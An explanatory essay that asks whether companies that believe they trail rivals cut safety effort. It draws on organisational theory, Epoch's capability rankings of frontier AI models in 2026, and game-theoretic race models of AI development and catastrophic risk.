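# Do Companies That Think They Are Behind Spend Less on Safety? Evidence from Older Industries and AI

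## What it means for a company to believe it is behind

Companies that compete over a new technology divide their money and time between improving the product and making it safe. A carmaker's crash tests, or the weeks an AI developer spends testing a model before release, use money and time that could go to work that wins customers. People who worry about races between AI companies often argue that a company's leaders cut safety work to catch up once they think a rival has overtaken them. The same argument would apply to carmakers and telephone companies, which went through races of this kind long before. It is also plausible that a company with a reputation to protect becomes more careful under pressure.

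An *incumbent* is an established company with a market position to lose, as opposed to a new entrant. A company can be an incumbent in one market and an entrant in another. *Perceived lag* is the belief among a company's decision-makers that a rival is ahead or about to be, whether or not that is true. *Actual lag* is how far a company trails a rival on an outside measure such as test scores, product release dates, users or sales. At any given time, the company ahead on such a measure is the leader and the one behind is the laggard. *Safety effort* is the money, staff, computing power, testing time and release conditions that a company devotes to preventing harm. The definition covers more than money because a company can leave its safety budget unchanged and still halve the time it allows for testing.

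A company can easily be wrong about whether it is behind. Suppose a carmaker hears from a supplier that its main rival will launch an electric van in March, and its managers cut road testing from sixteen weeks to six to launch first. The rival's battery has failed and its van is two years off, so the carmaker was never behind, but it reduced its safety effort because it believed it was. Now suppose instead that the rival's van is nearly ready, but nobody at the carmaker knows, and the full sixteen weeks of testing go ahead. A researcher who had only the launch dates would classify the carmaker as a leader in the first case and a laggard in the second, and would conclude that being behind makes companies careful.

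A company believes it is behind when its managers do, though they may disagree with each other and with the engineers. Managers occasionally put this belief on record, as when Google's management declared a "code red" in 2022 and OpenAI's did the same in 2025. More often, outsiders have to infer it from memos, testimony and sudden changes of schedule.

### Who is ahead in AI depends on the measure

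Frontier AI companies, meaning those that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have an unusual number of outsiders keeping score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one of the most systematic measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index merges results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale. Not every model has taken every test, and an old test stops being informative once all the new models get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a statistical fit estimates all of them together from one equation:

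expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, itself a competitor, funded the paper, and some DeepMind safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

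Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 174 on Epoch's index, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had risen 24 points in the fifteen months since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a five-point lead was worth about three months of progress. The lead lasted roughly a week. By 17 November Epoch rated OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about level with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described the two as the models that top the index.

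Leads this short are normal. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If perceived lag includes the belief that a rival is *about* to be ahead, managers at every frontier AI company have grounds for it nearly all the time, so researchers have few secure leaders to compare them with.

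The scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch reports a range for each model that should contain the true value with 90% probability. In its mid-2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (range 158.2 to 169.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (range 158.4 to 170.3). Nobody could have told from those figures which company was behind. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model 166, three points below its November score, presumably because Epoch refits the scale as new results come in.

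Other evaluators rank the models differently. Lee had GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind it on software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used the firm's own index, put the same model five points behind Fable 5.1 overall. Evaluators also disagreed about the next pair of models. On the day Epoch had GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's model second. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. In late November, an OpenAI executive could have found a respectable source to support believing that the company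 was ahead, level or behind.

Ranking companies by users or revenue can give yet another order, since customers don't choose on index scores alone. They also care about price. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, and a company could win a lot of business with a cheaper model while a rival held the top score. A company whose software is already on people's phones can gain users with a weaker model. And a model with a high score may not produce work that a customer can use. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and all six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

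Outsiders also can't test some models. Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. The general public gets it as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply to use it as Mythos. Companies also measure themselves in private. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. So managers know their own next model in detail but have to guess at everyone else's. A manager whose judgement looks wrong by the public ranking may have been right about a model the public had not seen.

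### Three predictions

Research on organisations offers two well-developed accounts of what managers do when results disappoint, and they make different predictions. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers judge performance against an aspiration level, the result they treat as the line between success and failure. Rivals' results often set that line. Managers mostly carry on as before until performance falls below it, and then they search for a fix. Later researchers in this tradition expect managers to accept more risk during that search. A company that believes it is behind sees itself as below the line, so releasing a product with less testing to catch up would fit the prediction well.

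The findings are less tidy than the theory. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a review that pools many earlier studies, reports that results vary and sometimes conflict. It suggests that much of the conflict goes away once researchers separate different kinds of feedback and action. *Constrained Growth* tries to explain why some managers facing a shortfall take risks and others avoid them. It argues that organisations with little operating experience have less to cushion them if a gamble fails. If so, an old incumbent may survive a failed gamble that would put an entrant out of business.

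Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015) raise a different problem, that researchers tend to treat change and risk as one thing. They propose that managers make changes when they see a problem for the organisation, and take risks when they fear a loss to themselves. The distinction matters for safety because a company can change without putting anybody in more danger, for example by reorganising its research teams after a rival's launch. If they are right, researchers would want to know about the managers' own jobs and bonuses as well as the company's market share.

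The second account predicts caution, or at least rigidity. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat to vital interests has similar effects on individuals, groups and organisations. People take in less information, from fewer channels. Control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. The organisation then falls back on whatever it has learned to do best. They based this argument on a review of earlier research, much of it on stress in individuals, and collected no new data, so its extension to large companies is the part that most needs support. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still listed as open questions which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

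Threat rigidity is a theory about perceived lag. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied it to a company that was cutting staff, define a threat as a situation in which people *perceive* coming harm to their vital interests. A false rumour about a rival should therefore trigger threat rigidity as readily as a true one.

The third prediction is that a company far enough behind gives up. If most of the reward goes to the winner and the gap is too wide to close, extra effort achieves very little, and managers do better to put the money into another product. Such a company has no reason to cut testing in order to win, but it may also have little reason to keep paying for safety staff.

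These predictions could all be right about different companies. Managers who are slightly behind may take more risks, those who fear for the company's survival may fall back on habit, and those who see no way to catch up may drop out. The predictions are therefore hard to refute unless someone says in advance which situation a company is in. They also don't directly address safety effort. A company could respond to a shortfall with a huge, risky research project and still test generously. Whether a rigid company protects the public depends on whether its habit is to test for a long time or to ship early and repair later. Narrower attention could also keep a safety engineer's warning from reaching the few people who make the decisions.

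### Judging the cases

A company that thinks it is behind can respond in ways other than cutting safety effort. It can change its lobbying, for instance by asking for rules that would slow the leader or for relief from rules that slow its own work. *Performance, Aspirations, and Market Versus Nonmarket Investment* points out that earlier studies of firms below their aspiration level looked only at market responses such as research spending, although firms also deal with governments. A company can also merge with a competitor, find a partner, delay its product, or change nothing. One response can replace another. For example, a company that persuades a regulator to drop a test does not need to skip it.

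Four questions help to tell whether a case supports the claim that perceived lag lowers safety effort.

1. Did managers believe at the time that they were behind? The best evidence dates from before anyone knew how things would turn out. Executives who explain a failure afterwards have a motive to blame the competition.
2. Were they right? This takes an outside measure for the same date and, as the AI rankings show, sometimes more than one.
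3. Did safety effort fall, compared with the company's own earlier practice or with its rivals? Six weeks of testing mean nothing without a baseline. If the leader also went from sixteen weeks to six, being behind is probably not the reason.
4. Does something else explain it? Better tools can shorten a test without weakening it. A new chief executive, a general squeeze on costs or a change in the law can cut safety effort at a company that feels perfectly secure.

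Even with good answers to all four questions, the choice of cases can mislead. After a disaster, investigators, lawyers and journalists find the memo in which a manager worried about a competitor. Companies whose managers felt just as far behind but shipped a safe product don't get this scrutiny. Suppose managers at 160 of 200 companies think they trail a competitor, and one company in twenty suffers a disaster whether or not its managers think so. Eight disasters then occur at companies that felt behind and two at companies that didn't. Someone who reads the ten accident reports will find worry about rivals in 80% of them and may conclude that such worry is dangerous, although it made no difference in this example. They would have to look at the 190 companies without a disaster to see that. At frontier AI companies, where leads last weeks or months, the share of managers who feel behind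 is probably higher still, which would make this mistake even easier to make.

Disasters are also a poor measure of safety effort, since a company can skip its tests and avoid an accident, or test for a year and miss the fault. Companies that felt behind and kept testing therefore deserve as much attention as those known for disasters. So do market leaders that took the risk with no rival close, because fear of being behind can't have motivated their managers. Looking for such cases only partly corrects the bias towards disasters. Companies rarely write much about a decision to keep the normal schedule, so even a careful search will find more records of trouble.

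## Race models: when the company behind gains from cutting safety

The theories of aspiration levels and threat rigidity describe how managers react to bad news, sometimes badly. Economists and AI researchers have also used race models to work out what a company would do if its managers calculated well and expected their rivals to do the same. In these simplified mathematical models, several teams compete to build something first, and each team decides how careful to be. If cutting safety is the best choice for a well-run company that is behind, better management won't prevent it.

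### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this kind for AI, and several later papers start from it. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. This is the safety-performance tradeoff in its starkest form, since every unit of safety costs a unit of score. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's safety level matters for the outcome, because nobody else's AI gets built.

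A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Capability nearly always decides the race if µ is 10, but a reckless weak team can easily beat a careful strong one if µ is 0.1.

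Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because a working AI is worth 1 in its own hands and 1 − e in a rival's. The cut therefore gains it ε × se/µ. The cut also costs it ε/n, because a disaster is now slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

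s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, it gives exactly 1. Neither team cuts anything, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, the general solution becomes s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. In the two-team example, that is x/2. To check this, suppose the rival sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is then the other half, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team that scores x − s wins with probability x − s. With enmity at 1, the team benefits only from winning safely, so its expected payoff is (x − s) × s, which is largest at s = x/2.

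A team that knows it is weak therefore takes more risk. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, while one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and would cause a disaster four times out of five if it won. This resembles the popular claim about laggards, except that the weaker team in a pair never wins, because each team's score is half its capability. Disaster is likely when both teams are weak. If the two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

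Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the top team's lead over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and doing so is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which rearranges to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader always wins, and it chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't make it worthwhile for a rival to overtake it. That level is Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than e.

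In the example e is 1, so the leader's safety simply equals its lead. A team that is 0.7 ahead runs a 30% risk of disaster, and a team that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. A lead of size Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, so the overall risk is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

or about 42%. All of that danger comes from how a close second place changes the leader's behaviour. The runner-up never builds anything, however many precautions it was ready to drop, and an investigator looking into the disaster would find a company that had been ahead from start to finish.

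The same formulas show what happens with less enmity or more teams. These are the disaster risks when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model. More teams usually raise it, but when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. More information raises the risk in every row here, although later models with other assumptions about what rivals know partly reverse that result.

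### When a laggard gambles

In that model, the company with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In reality, a company that is behind sometimes wins anyway, and it can also wait and try to catch up.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, allowed for both. They wrote about states racing for military technology, but much of the structure fits companies deciding when to launch a product. Two players each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each has some chance of moving up a level at the end of every round. In each round a player can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or, if it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs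 no risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the players. Enmity is below 1, so both players would rather lose than cause a disaster.

Suppose that, in a single round, a laggard that waits is certain to lose, so its payoff is −e, where e is enmity. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing. Deploying is then worth −0.2 − 0.6e, which is better than −e if enmity is above 0.5. If the laggard is so far behind that it has only a 2% chance of winning, with the same 20% chance of disaster, deploying is better only if enmity is above 0.91.

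In the full game a laggard also has a reason to wait, since it may catch up, but the pattern is similar. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or that faces only moderate enmity, doesn't use a risky technology unless it draws level. A capable laggard that faces high enmity uses it while still behind. If that laggard does draw level, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the shared risk falls. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck won't cheat if they are likely enough to get caught, and those far behind give up. Those a little way back can still win, but only by cheating.

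Helping a laggard catch up can make a race safer or more dangerous. A desperate laggard no longer needs to take risks, but one that was holding back now has a technology worth deploying. A laggard that takes risks can also push the leader to act early, since the leader can end the race by winning before the laggard causes a disaster.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find close races more dangerous. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether a laggard can win without catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it can't, so a distant laggard is no threat and the leader has less reason to cut safety. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, an inferior technology can still win the race, and a player with more knowledge can achieve the same performance with less risk. Which model suits a given industry depends on whether an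 inferior product can still take the market.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous overall. In one numerical example, with enmity set at 0.3, both players deploy the most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back. Above 20% both players hold back until they are level, and then they deploy only the weaker version. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both players to deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A company could spend more on safety and still add to the total danger if that spending leads it to launch when it otherwise wouldn't.

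None of this depends on people actually calculating this way. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether they do.

### More companies, less safety

Both models so far concern who is ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines the number of companies in the race. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

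When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives. The no-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model helps explain why. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it is seldom harmed by cutting its own precautions, while every cut still improves its odds of winning. Having more rivals pushes leaders as well as laggards to cut safety.

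Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

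Some made-up numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 80 to the winner if it goes well, everyone loses 100 if it goes badly, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A company with no rivals would not build it, because the expected value is −10. But if three other companies are already racing, and the risk is the same whether or not this one joins, it expects −50 by staying out. Joining gives it a one-in-four chance of being the winner, which adds 10 and brings its expected value to −40, so it does better by joining. All four companies can reason this way even though each would prefer that none of them had started.

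In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it makes the outcome more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the critical number. Below it, firms can spend the extra money on safety as well as speed, which reduces the danger. Limiting computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI down, could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race among three AI companies, from automating machine-learning engineering to building systems that surpass human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under a common limit on research they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes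 them as illustrative. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the research share the scenario requires. The finding that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the gap therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed.

The two papers differ on how much one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can make the whole race safer, and sometimes better for every firm, by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partially, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

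### Does safety always cost speed?

All of these models need some conflict between being careful and getting ahead, and in practice there usually is one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists testing, data preparation and research into a product's social effects, which all take money and time. It also lists limits on performance, such as a lower top speed for a self-driving car, and the income a company gives up when it decides a product is too harmful to build.

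But a racing company doesn't have to take the resources from safety. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between research, safety and serving customers. The racing companies keep safety at a fixed 5%, so any extra research takes computing power from serving customers, and an outsider who looked only at safety budgets would see no decline. The race is still dangerous because the companies reach each new level of capability after fewer months of safety research. Even a rule that made every company use 25% of its computing power for safety would only lower the model's chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%.

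Some safety work also improves the product. A travel agency's chatbot that invents legal advice about cancellations is both unsafe and less useful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' assumption. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of safety work. A company that is behind has no reason to drop training that improves its product, so I expect it to cut other safety work, such as a month of tests for a rare danger that no customer would notice.

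### How much does the winner take?

Enmity is high when coming second is nearly worthless. Askell and colleagues point out that second place in a new technology is often worth more than that. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear, and these advantages sometimes outweigh the benefits of being first. The race may also have no finish line. Companies would still hurry to stay in front, especially if the gaps were small, but they could win back a lost lead. The short leads on Epoch's index fit this kind of race better than one with a single prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning.

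Managers act on what they believe about the prize, though. A manager convinced that the first company to reach AGI will dominate every market will behave as if enmity were close to 1, even if their own company would do well in second place.

Companies could also sign a windfall clause, promising that whichever of them wins will give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the companies sign before a clear leader emerges, the right clause can in theory bring complete safety and raise every company's expected payoff. A company that already knows it is winning has less to gain from signing.

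### When unsafe products cost their makers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how much can depend on that. Let π be the probability that an AI system is safe, V its value, I the cost of building it and D the cost of a disaster to each side. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

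going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second = −(1 − π)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I. This difference does not depend on the size of the disaster, so making the disaster ten times worse would not make either side less eager to go first.

D cancels out only if the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed until the system was safer, it would avoid some of the danger, and D would affect the company's decision again. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way. A company that thinks its rival is about to launch will make the same assumption, whether or not the rival is close to launching.

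A company has more reason to hurry if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 50%, it expects to gain an extra tenth of D by going first. Because D is the harm from a disaster, the more the company fears a disaster, the more it wants to hurry.

A penalty that falls only on the company responsible does not cancel. Armstrong and colleagues left penalties out, but their method extends to one easily. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster pays an extra L. Winning is then worth se − L(1 − s) more than losing, and each small cut in safety costs the winner 1 + L times as much as before. If nobody knows any capability, the balance becomes

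(se − L(1 − s))/µ = (1 + L)/n

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the safety level without a penalty is 0.4. A penalty as large as the value of success raises it to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 10%.

This calculation ignores the limits of real penalties. In Tan's two-player race, the penalty has to reach 2D before a company waits as long as society would want, and no company could pay that for a global catastrophe. Tan suggests making developers deposit money before release, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Smaller penalties still help, particularly against disasters that society would survive. But a laggard that expects to go out of business if it loses may not care much about a fine it wouldn't be around to pay. In a version of Stafford and colleagues' model where a disaster mainly hurts the player that deployed the technology,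 capable laggards facing high enmity still gambled.

A company that cuts safety can also lose customers. In Tsoy's model, several firms build products on one supplier's AI model. Accidents cost these firms money through fines or lost reputation, so a firm with a safer product has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Higher fines increase spending further. If doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, then doubling the cost of each accident makes firms want about 41% more safety data.

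The supplier has weaker incentives because it pays for safety training that benefits every firm using its model but recovers only part of that benefit in fees. It may therefore spend too little. Frontier AI companies are often in the supplier's position. Fierce competition can also shrink the firms' profits so much that they spend less on safety after all. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike, so it cannot show what a company that is behind would do.

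These incentives work best when customers can tell which product is unsafe and are themselves the people it harms. Askell and colleagues doubt that this holds for advanced AI, because buyers can't easily inspect a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A company that is behind and fears losing customers may therefore keep testing for embarrassing mistakes that customers would notice in the first week, but spend less time on dangers that would take years to appear or that nobody could trace back to it.

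## Models of belief: what companies infer about their rivals

In most of the race models so far, companies either know their position in the race or are aware that they don't know it. Real managers have to guess their position, and they act on that guess even if it is wrong.

### Close races and lopsided ones

Armstrong and colleagues found more risk when teams could see each other's capabilities, but in their model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of that model but let luck play a part. Their racers are two states, though the mathematics would be the same for two companies. Performance is again capability minus safety, and a side wins with probability

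P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

where m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with new versions of an existing technology.

The equilibrium is easy to work out when enmity is 1. The benefit of a little more safety then balances the lower chance of winning at

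s = 1 / (m × probability of losing)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two equal rivals each lose half the time, so both choose 2/m. They take no risk at all if m is 2, but if m is 20 they choose a safety level of 0.1 and the winner causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

The next table shows what happens at m = 6 when both sides know the gap in capability.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
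|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 82% | 19% |

A wide gap makes the race safer, even though the laggard cuts safety further. The laggard's behavior fits the popular claim, but the overall risk falls because the leader can be careful and still usually win.

Learning a rival's position can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. The leader is careful when the two sides learn that they are far apart, but both cut safety when they learn that they are level. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In a numerical comparison with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that a small cut in safety no longer decides a close race, and rivals who know each other's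 capabilities quickly stop making it. A side that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change, so it keeps taking the risk.

With the same numbers, suppose a company has an advantage of 1 but its managers think they are 0.5 behind. They choose a safety level of 0.23 instead of 0.95. If the rival knows the true gap and assumes that the leader does too, the mistaken leader wins almost every time, and the risk of disaster is 77% instead of 19%. The opposite mistake does no harm in this example. A company that is 1 behind but thinks it is 1 ahead chooses 0.95 and nearly always loses to a careful leader, and the risk falls to about 5%.

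Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the country that was ahead thought it was behind. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. This is a clear case of perceived lag without actual lag, but it is weaker evidence about safety effort, since building weapons quickly is not the same as skipping precautions. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning it was ahead, so fear of being behind can hardly explain the whole build-up.

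### Will the rival stop?

Managers also have to guess what a rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms. Each advances a dangerous technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of disaster per unit of time depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

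A firm in a level race keeps going as long as

proportional gain in its profit from further development > hazard rate

where it works out the gain as if its rival stood still. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its market at a rate of 30% a year, and the customers it expects to take from an equal rival add another 50%. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. It takes about three and a half years to reach 80%. Without the hope of taking customers, the firms would stop once it reached 30%, after about one year.

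This hope is mistaken, because the rival moves forward too. But if each firm can instantly see the other stop, the race never goes past the three-and-a-half-year point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

That reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there are others in which they stop. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is a constant 1 a year, so a disaster arrives after about one year on average, but the endless race is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. Slow news alone is therefore a poor explanation for such a race.

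Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. How the race goes then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the same example and an average news delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or never stop. Neither will stop first without expecting the other to stop too.
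- Above about 17%, it can pay to stop first, and an endless race becomes unlikely. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears and firms need to put the chance at about 38% to avoid an endless race. Firms need more trust when the technology is safer, since they have less to gain by stopping.

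Faster news doesn't always help either. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. They can't when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race can end.

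A false belief about a rival does as much harm here as a true one. If two rational firms each think the other is crazy, both will keep racing, and neither will ever see evidence that it is wrong. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks as evidence that the companies would prefer a joint pause, but in their model that preference helps only if rivals believe it exists.

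### Models that rivals can't see

A company can also race in secret while appearing to hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this in a model where firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than firms can develop at full speed. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI model in use is ahead of safety research. Two firms can hold back by developing no faster than safety research advances, each knowing that the other will race if it sees its rival exceed that pace.

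But a firm sees its rival's model only on release. If models stay internal for a time L, a firm can develop at full speed for that long before anyone responds, and its rival can never catch up. The longer L is, the more tempting it is to develop at full speed.

An example with made-up numbers shows how long models can stay hidden before restraint fails. Suppose safety research moves at half the full speed of development. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20% a year, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If the hazard rate is 15% a year whenever models are ahead of safety research, the firms can sustain restraint if models stay hidden for no more than about three years. If the hazard rate is 11%, the limit is about six months. Below 10%, restraint fails even without secrecy, and at 20% or above, it is possible however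 long models stay hidden. Even where restraint is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race.

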